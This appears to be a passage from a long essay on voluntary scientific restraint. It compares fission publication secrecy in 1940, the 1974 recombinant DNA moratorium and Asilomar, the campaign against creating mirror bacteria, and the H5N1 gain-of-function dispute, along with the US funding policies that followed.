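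By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin and a new member of the National Academy of Sciences, had proposed that the Academy's research council take charge. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940 and Weart to around the start of June. The council set up a committee for all fields of possible military interest, with Breit in charge of uranium. When editors had doubts about a paper, they sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to five colleagues and then told the editor whether to print it. The group let harmless papers through and shared sensitive ones with a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the system covered all American fission research, although no law required anyone to take part.

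### Why the second attempt held

The war had changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he "should have been opposed to any such procedure". The war had also made secrecy easier to coordinate. In 1939 the plan needed laboratories in four countries to trust one another. By June 1940 the British had already stopped publishing on fission and France was falling, so American physicists had much less reason to fear that a foreign colleague would publish first.

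The role of editors and of protecting authors' credit is easy to overstate, because the failed plan of 1939 included both. Breit added the authority of a national body and a routine that did not depend on Szilard's personal contacts. The routine also moved the decision to publish from the author to a group. McMillan and Abelson would have had no reason to ask anyone's permission, but an editor who had been told what to look for could have sent their letter to Breit. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a similar shift to group decisions as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse.

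A submission date protects a scientist's claim to a discovery, but it would not have brought the Paris team the money they hoped to get from publishing. It also does little good unless the paper is eventually printed. In America, Tate had the papers printed. On 5 March 1946, he forwarded those that authors had "voluntarily withheld" and warned that publishing them might attract criticism (APS News, 2024). Two letters on the discovery of plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg's team had submitted during the war, were also published only after it ended (Inference, 2021).

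British authors fared worse. In November 1940 the physicist Patrick Blackett sent the Royal Society four short papers on fission that had been withheld from publication for secrecy, and admitted he had forgotten about them for some months. The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007) reported that they were rediscovered 66 years later.

### The research went on

The physicists had stopped publishing their research but continued doing it. Smyth records that the US Army and Navy provided $6,000 for materials in February 1940, Columbia received a $40,000 contract in November, and a year later there were sixteen approved projects totaling about $300,000. In December 1942 Fermi's team, by then in Chicago, achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

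Five of the six members of Breit's group also sat on the government committee that directed uranium research from the summer of 1940, so they could read the withheld papers and use them. The physicists gave up immediate recognition but kept the work, the funding and the results, which was a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning the subject. The episode is therefore weak evidence that scientists would agree to leave a promising question alone, since nobody asked these physicists to do so.

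### Did the silence mislead Germany?

The best-known argument for the secrecy concerns graphite, a form of carbon. Many reactors need a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many, and the main candidates were graphite and heavy water, a rare form of water. German physicists chose heavy water and never obtained enough. Weart argued that they had wrongly concluded from their own measurements that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. He thought the figure Fermi withheld might have corrected them and "conceivably" changed the course of the war.

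Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, re-examined the wartime reports and concluded instead that Germany's decision not to use graphite was a reasonable response to shortages and wartime priorities. German industrial graphite contained more impurities than any that Fermi's group considered, and a physicist at Göttingen had identified the problem by 1941. The German army knew about the impurities when it reviewed the programme in February 1942, but judged it practically impossible to make purer graphite. Germany was also desperately short of coke, the raw material for graphite, and its steel industry needed coke too. The Americans also had doubts about graphite, and Szilard and Fermi seriously considered other materials until physicists learned of an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42.

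Their study is mainly about whether the German physicist Walther Bothe made a fatal mistake, so it does not settle what would have happened if he had read Fermi's figure in 1940. An encouraging American result might have kept the Germans interested in graphite for longer. But they would still have lacked the coke, and the claim that secrecy over graphite changed the war now looks doubtful.

The case for withholding Turner's paper has a similar weakness. Weart thought the paper could have given the Germans an essential clue, but Plokhy reports that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a member of Werner Heisenberg's group in Germany, came up with its central idea in 1940 anyway. The silence also hurt the Allies, because the British too thought carbon was an unlikely choice and did not have Fermi's result to correct that view.

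### What the missing papers gave away

Fission had been widely discussed in public. Turner's January 1940 review cited nearly a hundred papers from the previous year, and newspapers covered the field eagerly. In May 1940 a historian at Yale mailed a front-page *New York Times* story on uranium to his father, a leading Soviet scientist. Plokhy traces the Soviet Academy's uranium commission, founded that July, to this clipping. Breit's committee controlled journals but not newspaper reporting.

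The disappearance of fission papers also gave information away. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet programme's leader, later said that the complete lack of an American response to this discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb project existed. The bookseller Ptak quotes his remark from Herbert York's book *The Advisers*. The biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* describes how Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, kept looking for uranium research in his spare time and noticed that the once regular foreign articles had disappeared. He concluded that other countries had made the subject secret because they were building a bomb, and wrote to senior scientists and officials and, in April 1942, to Stalin.

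The signal was strong because the change was abrupt and affected a whole field. It was also poorly hidden. TIME reported that the National Academy had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one for lack of new work it could print. Breit's group could approve harmless papers, but few were submitted once most physicists had moved to war work.

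On 28 September 1942 Stalin approved the resumption of uranium research, which had stopped after the German invasion. How much Flyorov's letters contributed is uncertain. The Soviet official responsible for wartime science remembered them as an essential factor. A 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books considers it unclear whether the letter to Stalin alone would have made a difference, because Soviet intelligence had also obtained a secret British report that a bomb was feasible. Another review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, credits the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, with first drawing Stalin's attention to the Western plans in early 1942. Flyorov had reached the same conclusion without seeing the intelligence reports.

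## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

Physicists in 1940 continued their fission research but kept the results secret. Biologists have twice called a halt to a kind of research and publicly explained why. In 1974 they paused some recombinant DNA experiments that several laboratories could already do. In 2024 a group asked everyone to give up the idea of building mirror bacteria, which are cells made of mirror-image molecules. Some members of the group had hoped to build these bacteria themselves, and the ability to do so was probably at least a decade away.

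### The letter of 1974

Around 1972, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, gave up a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria, but his decision bound nobody else. Two years later, his Stanford colleague Stanley Cohen was receiving requests for plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry foreign genes into bacteria. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some came from scientists who planned the same kind of experiment that Berg had given up. Berg recalled being "really shocked".

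By then Berg was leading a committee for the National Academy of Sciences, which scientists at a 1973 conference had asked to look into the hazards. In July 1974 *Science* published the committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists throughout the world to join its members in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee also asked colleagues to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask them to stop.

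The committee worried that a new gene might escape and spread among people, animals or plants with unpredictable effects. Most of this work used *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of them harmful. Berg and colleagues admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that scientists might have to postpone or even abandon some worthwhile experiments. They asked the NIH director to have the hazards studied and guidelines written, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

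The request was fairly easy to accept because it was temporary and covered only a small part of the field. The signatories were also giving something up, since the letter's references credit four of the eleven with experiments that joined DNA from different sources. Scientists elsewhere could see that some of their strongest competitors had stopped.

### Seven months without the experiments

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. Still, it is plausible that everyone complied, because the pause lasted about seven months and a scientist who broke it could earn credit only by publishing the result, which would have exposed the breach.

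In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers and other guests. The organisers' account, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), emphasises the question of whether the pause should end. The participants decided that most of the work could resume, with safeguards matched to its estimated risk, but that a few of the most dangerous experiments should still wait.

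People now often cite Asilomar as a model of scientists governing themselves. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the historian Luis Campos tells Ornes (2026) that it was "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides. Campos says the attendees did not start on guidelines until the lawyers brought up liability and laboratory leaks. This fits the view of Kempner and colleagues that scientists accept limits partly to stay out of trouble. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, turned against the idea. In *The Doomsday Organism*, Zadeh quotes his complaint that colleagues were deferring research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers".

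### From a promise to a grant condition

The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, within two years of Berg's letter, turning an informal constraint into a formal one. The guidelines sorted experiments by risk and required stricter containment for the riskier ones. The NIH funded much of the biomedical research at American universities and could withdraw money from a laboratory that broke the rules.

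The stakes had risen by 1977, when groups at Harvard and the University of California, San Francisco, were racing to clone the gene for insulin, the hormone that many people with diabetes inject. That September the journalist Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* that the San Francisco group had used a plasmid before the NIH had certified it. The researchers had destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, but outsiders learned of the episode only months later.

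This breached the 1976 guidelines, not the 1974 pause, which had ended two years earlier. The breach was mild, since an NIH committee had already approved the plasmid and only the final certification was missing. Still, it suggests why a promise among colleagues might not have lasted. Researchers lost little by waiting a few months in 1974, when nobody was close to a product, but in 1977 a delay of a few weeks could decide who came first.

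Grant conditions did not bind companies that took no federal money. Herbert Boyer, who also signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Two years later, its scientists and their academic partners got bacteria to make human insulin. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in the late 1970s, as experience suggested that most of the work was safe.

### What Asilomar left out

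The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the social consequences of genetic engineering. The campaign group GMWatch (2025) quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who wrote that the meeting excluded human genetic intervention and "possible abuses of the research" and dealt with "the means, not the ends". In 1975 the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer also complained, in a passage that Inf'OGM (2025) reprints, that nobody at Asilomar had explicitly considered the work as a possible prelude to engineering plants, animals and eventually people.

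The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible. Biologists knew how to think about leaks and could reduce them with better containment. They had no comparable remedy for a government that wanted a weapon, and a four-day meeting that also took on weapons and human genetics might have settled nothing. But the resulting rules dealt only with accidents and left deliberate misuse to others.

### How the fear of mirror bacteria arose

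Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each, such as left-handed proteins and right-handed DNA. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. A whole mirror cell exists only in theory, but chemists already make individual mirror molecules and hope to use them as drugs, because the body's enzymes can hardly break them down.

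In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to think of daring projects for the National Science Foundation (NSF). Mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who builds synthetic cells, told Ornes that "everybody" there thought the idea was cool. The NSF awarded about $4 million to a team that included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota. Chinese and European funders paid for related work.

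Chemists had briefly pointed out the danger in 1992, after the first synthesis of a mirror protein, but the prospect seemed too remote to take seriously. Nobody at the 2019 meeting suppressed the question about danger. Glass recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended, and that chemists and biologists didn't know how far each other's work had come. This resembles the "unknown unknowns" that Kempner's interviews could not detect, except that here the unasked question was about danger, and the research went ahead.

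The doubts came from outside. In 2019 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker concerned with catastrophic risks, began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of MIT, including work on mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt described his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none of them could find a flaw in Esvelt's reasoning. Through late 2023 and early 2024 a growing group, including Adamala, tried to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

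They could not refute it to their own satisfaction. The immunologist Timothy Hand was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. Then he looked at the earlier steps of the immune response and realized that the cells that first detect an invader use receptors that depend on handedness, so the body might never start to respond. Glass said that the longer he listened to such arguments, the more ill he felt about his last 20 years of work.

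Bostrom and colleagues recommend roughly this procedure against the unilateralist's curse, with the people who could act pooling their evidence before any of them acts. The group could do this because the field was small and the danger was still years away. Before publishing, its members also briefed the White House, the NIH, the NSF, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore.

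### The warning in *Science*

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024), which is backed by a 299-page technical report, argues that immune systems rely heavily on handedness to recognise bacteria, as do the viruses that infect bacteria. Mirror bacteria might therefore infect people, animals and plants while meeting little resistance, and spread like an invasive species with few predators. The paper's 38 authors "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They say that most of them began as sceptics.

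The scientists who warned against creating mirror bacteria do not trust containment. Biologists could engineer a mirror bacterium to depend on a substance found only in the laboratory, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and someone could remove it on purpose. Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

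Their proposal therefore goes further than Berg's. The 1974 signatories asked for a pause until scientists could meet and assess the hazards. Adamala and colleagues want no one to create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence emerges that it would be safe, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to begin. They ask funders to refuse such projects, and recommend steps to prevent the production of the most important precursors, such as a complete mirror genome. They want no new limits on making mirror molecules for drugs and research, or on most efforts to build ordinary cells from scratch.

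Publishing a warning can also draw attention to the thing it warns against, as physicists feared in 1939. Adamala and colleagues could be more open than Szilard because their readers would not have the major advances and the great deal of money still needed to build a mirror bacterium.

### Who gave up the goal, and who backed them

Adamala halted her work on mirror cells and did not renew the grant, according to the GGR Newsletter. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the biochemist Michael Kay also once hoped to help create mirror life and now opposes it. Kay has worked towards mirror-molecule drugs for decades, as he explains in Undark's *Reflecting on the Risks of 'Mirror Life'* (2025), and the proposed limits would not restrict that research. Other projects shrank or ended. As of July 2026, Ireland knew of no group still trying to make a mirror organism (*'Mirror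 life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026).

The first collective endorsement came in February 2025, when about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. They drafted statements called entreaties, 27 of which were published. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* explains that each needed at least 30 named participants. One entreaty opposes creating mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. By April, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for governance to prevent its creation.

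The anniversary meeting drew some of the same criticism as the original. The Center for Genetics and Society (2025) published a statement, signed by 49 organisations among others, that challenged the democratic legitimacy of any proposals from the conference. Inf'OGM objected that the participants had again been hand-picked and had met behind closed doors. A campaigner's newsletter, Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, complained that the participants could agree about a distant threat from mirror life but not about research on dangerous viruses that laboratories already have. The complaint has some force, because hardly anyone at the meeting stood to lose a current project over mirror life, while many virologists have careers in the disputed work. Influenza researchers had briefly paused some of this work in 2012.

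Official bodies then took up the issue. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In February 2026, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few foreseeable benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued its own brief in March. According to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), an American and a Chinese arms-control organisation jointly declared that nobody should ever create mirror organisms.

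Funders have not gone as far, and their responses differ. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders have said that they will not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) notes that UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared an immediate moratorium on work that leads directly to mirror life. Science and security researcher Filippa Lentzos of King's College London thinks a halt needs "something with teeth" and looks to funders and academic publishers to provide it.

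In late 2026, the halt still depends mainly on consensus and funders' policies. The Carnegie Endowment has convened an international working group to recommend where governments and scientific institutions should set limits, and scientists planned to discuss red lines in Singapore in September. Adamala and colleagues also suggested research on detecting mirror bacteria in case prevention fails. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported on a possible way to detect them.

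### The chemists' objections

The most prominent critic is Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes large mirror molecules. Zhu (2025) argued in *Nature* that a mirror organism "lies well beyond the reach of present-day science". Zhu's group needed nearly four years to synthesise a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest so far. A bacterium has hundreds to thousands of different components, and many have not yet been characterised. Scientists can't even assemble an ordinary living cell from natural parts. If such a remote danger justified a moratorium on basic research, Zhu wrote, the same reasoning would justify restrictions across biotechnology, chemistry, physics and computer science.

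Zhu told Peplow (2025), in *How should 'mirror life' research be restricted?*, that he has never wanted to build a mirror cell. The dispute is over a precursor, the simplified mirror ribosome his group has been working on since 2016. Ribosomes are the machinery cells use to make proteins. Zhu thinks a mirror version could greatly speed up drug discovery by producing mirror peptides, which are short proteins, in quantity. Adamala and others would draw the line at making a mirror ribosome, because they think getting from there to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Glass says a working one would shorten the usual estimate of 10 to 30 years for creating a mirror organism.

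Zhu proposes a later checkpoint, the first assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so regulators would still have time to act, and they would know more by then. This is reasonable if the first mirror cell would come long after the ordinary one. But a mirror ribosome might be built before the checkpoint is reached, and drug developers could already depend on it by then.

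Zhu warns against acting too early, saying it would have been premature to ban molecular cloning long before anyone made insulin with it. But biologists did halt part of that research in 1974, four years before bacteria made human insulin, and the halt did not prevent that advance. The example is a good argument against a broad, permanent ban, but not against a narrow pause.

Other critics doubt the danger itself. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, expects mirror bacteria to do badly because most food would have the wrong handedness for them and native microbes would compete fiercely. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the technical report, replies that enough nutrients have no handedness. Mirror bacteria might grow slowly, but with few predators they could still multiply faster than they died. Another critic, David Perrin, complained that the warning included too little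 about the immune system's capacity to respond and the many drugs available, according to the immunologists' newsletter AAI (2025).

Computer simulations from Fady's centre suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. Whether immune systems would recognise the bacteria is less certain, because some sugars on cell surfaces already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and immune systems recognise both. Scientists could test much of this with mirror molecules alone, and Fady's centre has listed experiments of this kind that would not bring a mirror organism any closer.

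Esvelt thinks the remaining uncertainty is mostly about which mirror bacterium would be worst, and he would pause the work indefinitely. Alexander Titus, a member of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, calls mirror life a "doomsday scenario" that distracts from measurable biological threats. Both positions depend on how much weight a catastrophe of unknown probability deserves, which laboratory results will only partly settle.

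Opinion is also more divided than Glass implied in saying that pretty much everyone agrees that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), written by the organisers of an October 2025 workshop in Washington, reports that some people see a self-replicating mirror system as an attractive platform for manufacturing or medicine, while others see it as a red line. People's views of the danger also do not always predict where they would set limits. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), Ellington, who doubts that mirror organisms would be dangerous, suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

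### Fifty years apart

Berg's committee had to act quickly because the experiments were already possible and colleagues were asking for the materials. Compliance was meaningful because the researchers who held back could have gone ahead that summer. Mirror biologists are renouncing work that they could not do for another ten years. They have therefore had far more time to check their reasoning and consult other fields, but they have also given up little so far, so their record is weak evidence of how the norm would hold under pressure.

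Restraint is also easier to maintain for mirror life, at least for now, because fewer groups are capable of the work. In 1974 several groups were already planning recombinant DNA experiments, and the technique was spreading to any laboratory that could obtain a plasmid. Today nobody can build a mirror cell, and only a few laboratories work on the hardest components. But the UN board warned that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, which would widen the range of people who might try.

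Neither halt faced a strong commercial interest at the start. The Asilomar organisers noted in 1975 that recombinant DNA had no practical application yet, although they expected some. Genentech was founded the next year. Mirror bacteria have no market today, but Glass can imagine a drug company announcing that it will build a perfectly contained mirror organism and asking the public to trust it.

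Safer substitutes helped in both cases. Nobody could study recombinant DNA without joining pieces of DNA, but scientists could do it under stricter containment and in weakened bacteria, so the Asilomar rules let most of them return to the work they had paused. With mirror life, the substitute avoids the dangerous organism altogether. Drug developers want mirror molecules, and according to *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from Glass's institute, JCVI, chemical synthesis can already meet any medical need for them. Zhu's slow progress with long proteins suggests that this is truer of small molecules than of large ones. The mirror ribosome is attractive because it might make large molecules better than chemical synthesis does, so giving it up could be the first step in avoiding the dangerous route that means losing something useful.

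## The unwritten rule against more dangerous pathogens

One of the 41 researchers in Kempner's interviews said that "every microbiologist knows not to make a more virulent pathogen". Kempner, Perlis and Merz quoted the remark in 2005 as an example of an unspoken rule shared by a whole community. Such a rule would be very valuable because it would keep people from creating some of the worst hazards in biology without enforcement. But within ten years of the interviews, two well-known laboratories had used public money to make a deadly flu virus more transmissible, and dozens of colleagues defended the work.

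### What life scientists said they had changed

Some biologists were holding back before that dispute began. In 2007 the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, surveyed life scientists about dual-use research, whose results can be used for both good and harm. They published the findings in 2009. According to the National Academies' methods chapter, *Approach*, they emailed 10,000 AAAS members, of whom 1,570 (16%) completed the questionnaire and another 384 answered part of it.

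The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* reports that 260 of the 1,744 people who answered one question (15%) had made at least one change to their research because someone might deliberately misuse it for bioterrorism. The most common change was talking less about their work (9%). About 4% had decided against a particular project or experiment, 3% had decided not to seek funding for one, and 3% had left a research area. Only 24 people, or 1%, had decided against submitting a manuscript.

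Most members of the committee behind the survey had expected it to find fewer changes. In an informal poll at a biosecurity meeting in Budapest in 2008, 43 of 59 participants guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had made any such change. Journals had seen little sign of such changes either. The American Society for Microbiology had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for dual-use problems, and only four had needed revision. Two others went unpublished because their authors would not give full methods. But most of the changes in the survey came before scientists submitted anything to journals.

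The survey is good evidence that quiet restraint existed, but the 15% figure is a poor measure of how common it was. About 80% of those invited did not reply, and people who worried about misuse may have been more likely to answer. AAAS kept the answers anonymous, so the committee could not check this. The committee described the survey as "generating hypotheses rather than providing conclusive results". Still, even if nobody else on the mailing list had changed anything, 260 people is far more than the experts in Budapest guessed.

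The survey also doesn't show whether the work people gave up was dangerous or harmless. About 4% had decided not to collaborate with particular people, and a few wrote comments that treated foreign scientists as a security risk. Ronald Atlas, who chaired the committee, said in Inside Defense's *Dual Awareness* that the changes might be a responsible answer to the risk of misuse, but some scientists might be overreacting.

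A federal advisory board had listed seven kinds of experiment that might need special review, including ones that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. Of the 82 respondents whose current research included any of these, 34% had changed something, compared with 14% of the others. But 30% of the 82 did not think their research was dual-use.

### Bird flu in ferrets

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from infected birds, but it did not spread from person to person. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes the fear at the time that it might mutate into a form both lethal and contagious. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a version that spread between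 ferrets, which flu researchers often use to model transmission in people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had a similar result. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* notes that the US government had funded both projects.

The immunologists Doherty and Thomas (2012) wrote in *Dangerous for ferrets* that Fouchier's experiment was widely discussed at the meeting, though not because of safety, and that other groups had apparently tried to do the same and failed. Fouchier himself called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" (quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*).

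Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which had drawn up the list of seven experiments, to review both papers. The board, which could only advise, recommended in December 2011 that the journals publish them without the details that would help someone misuse the work, and that approved researchers receive the full versions. In March 2012, after reviewing revised manuscripts, it voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. Both appeared that year.

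### Sixty days that became a year

In January 2012, while the board's first recommendation still stood, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They would do no research that led to H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and no experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. They said the pause would give people time to find solutions to the problems the work had raised.

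The pause continued for almost eight more months before three of the leading researchers called for it to end, saying that some countries had met the conditions for resuming and others were close. As one reason, they cited the draft funding rules that the NIH was discussing with flu researchers. In January 2013 the 39 original signatories and one new signatory declared the pause over, and the final American rules followed in February.

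Berg's committee stopped its experiments in 1974 because it did not know how dangerous they were. The flu researchers, by contrast, maintained that their work was safe and important, and said they were pausing because of the "intense public debate" around it. That fits Kempner and colleagues' view that a moratorium serves to reassure the public. The pause did keep both teams from following up their most important results for a year. But they already had those results and published them during the pause, so the episode is weak evidence of whether they would have given up the original experiments.

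### Surveillance, vaccines and the critics

According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the two teams wanted to find genetic changes that would let H5N1 spread among mammals, so that health officials could look for them in viruses circulating in nature. Supporters of such research also hope it will help them predict how viruses evolve and design vaccines before an outbreak. They argued that the work was urgent because a virus like this might evolve naturally. Every mutation in Fouchier's virus already existed in some natural bird flu strain, though no single strain had them all. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* points out that the virus could therefore have been evolving toward spread among mammals anyway.

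The researchers could also say that public bodies had asked for this kind of work. The NIH's infectious disease institute had raised its spending on influenza research from $196 million in 2006 to $261 million in 2007, partly out of concern about H5N1. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* argues that the two projects fitted both the recommendations of an expert panel at that institute and a 2009 World Health Organization research agenda. The WHO voiced concern about the experiments but expected that such studies could continue under appropriate conditions.

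Critics first worried about misuse. The advisory board's chair said the possible harm of publishing the two papers outweighed the benefits. Some scientists agreed with the board, while others wanted the papers published in full.

Accidents became the main concern in 2014, when the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported several failures in government laboratories. Staff had shipped anthrax samples they had failed to inactivate, found vials of smallpox virus that should have been destroyed decades earlier, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. These failures showed that some of the best-equipped laboratories made serious mistakes, though none of the incidents involved creating a more dangerous pathogen.

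Two groups of scientists then issued opposing statements. The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits and compared the work with safer ways of answering the same questions. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that the work was essential and that researchers could do it safely. They added that nobody could assess its risks and benefits accurately, because the results were so often unexpected.

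Epstein accepts that last argument for most basic research, where an experiment that leads nowhere wastes only money and effort. He rejects it when a failure could start a pandemic, because an unknown future benefit could then justify any amount of risk. For such cases he favours what he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, a test from the 2013 American rules. Under this test, scientists should make a dangerous pathogen only if something like it could plausibly arise without them, because otherwise their laboratory would be the only likely source of the outbreak they were preparing for.

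The H5N1 researchers could reasonably claim to pass that test, but the work still may not have been worth the risk. A list of mutations prevents an outbreak only if officials find the mutations in time and act on them.

### Agreement on the rule, disagreement on the case

Taken literally, the unwritten rule did not cover these experiments, because virulence means how severe a disease a pathogen causes, and the two teams had changed how well the virus spread. According to Doherty and Thomas, Kawaoka had started from a virus that one might expect to be less virulent than the natural one. But if the rule is meant to prevent the creation of something that could kill a great many people, it also applies to making a lethal virus more contagious.

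This let both sides endorse the principle. Scientists for Science argued that this work on dangerous pathogens served public health and that trained people could contain it, which amounts to treating it as an exception. It did not claim that making such pathogens was harmless in itself. An unwritten rule has no list of exceptions and nobody to judge them, so each laboratory decides whether its own project qualifies.

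The teams also had little reason to expect disapproval, which in Bicchieri's account helps sustain a norm. Funders had paid for the research, and the two projects' reviewers regarded them as a proper part of flu science. The objections came after the results. Kempner, Perlis and Merz had noticed the same pattern in other fields, where researchers sometimes learned of an unspoken rule only when legislators, journalists or colleagues accused them of breaking it.

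The interviewee was therefore probably right about what microbiologists would say, but the remark was a poor predictor of what they would do. The unwritten rule may still have kept many people away from experiments that had no public health purpose. Nobody has counted these cases, and the 2009 survey gives only indirect evidence of them.

Almost 90% of the biologists in that survey also agreed that the scientist leading a project should make the first assessment of its dual-use risk. That scientist knows the work best, but has usually already concluded that it is worth doing. Several groups were attempting the H5N1 experiment, so leaving the assessment to each lead scientist comes close to the situation Bostrom and colleagues describe, in which the most optimistic group decides for everyone.

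### From a pause to a ban

Since 2013 the US government has tried to turn the unwritten rule into conditions on its own funding.

| Date | Research covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | Voluntary pause by researchers |
| 2013 | The same, with H7N9, another bird flu, added in August | Extra review before the health department funds it |
| 2014–2017 | Making influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals | Pause in federal funding |
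| 2017 | Creating pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Review by the health department |
| 2024 | A similar but broader group, including pathogens that cause moderate disease | Review across the whole government, due to start in May 2025 |
| 2026 | Making any biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, if serious harm to society could follow | Ban on federal funding |

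The White House announced the funding pause in October 2014 in response to the laboratory accidents. Agency heads could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. During the pause, the National Academies held two symposia, a contractor analysed the risks and benefits, and the advisory board wrote recommendations. The health department ended the pause for its own research in December 2017, when it adopted a new review process.

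That process examined only four projects in seven years. It approved two with changes, let a third go ahead without its riskier parts and rejected the fourth. Epstein reports that the small number surprised people who had helped write the policy. It also seems low given a survey of 361 biosafety professionals, in which 63 said their institution did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein concludes that either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research was not being reviewed.

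The definitions caused trouble throughout. The usual name for this research, "gain-of-function", can refer to any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and most such changes are harmless. In July 2021 Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, shouted at each other in a Senate hearing over whether the NIH had funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Paul used the term for research that made a virus more harmful, which the Wuhan work had done, while Fauci used it for research that required special review, and the NIH had decided that this work did not.

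Researchers also objected to rules for experiments "reasonably anticipated" to create a dangerous pathogen, arguing that they do experiments because they don't know the outcome. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent an accident has to apply before the experiment. The 2024 policy tried to address the objection by covering outcomes that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood".

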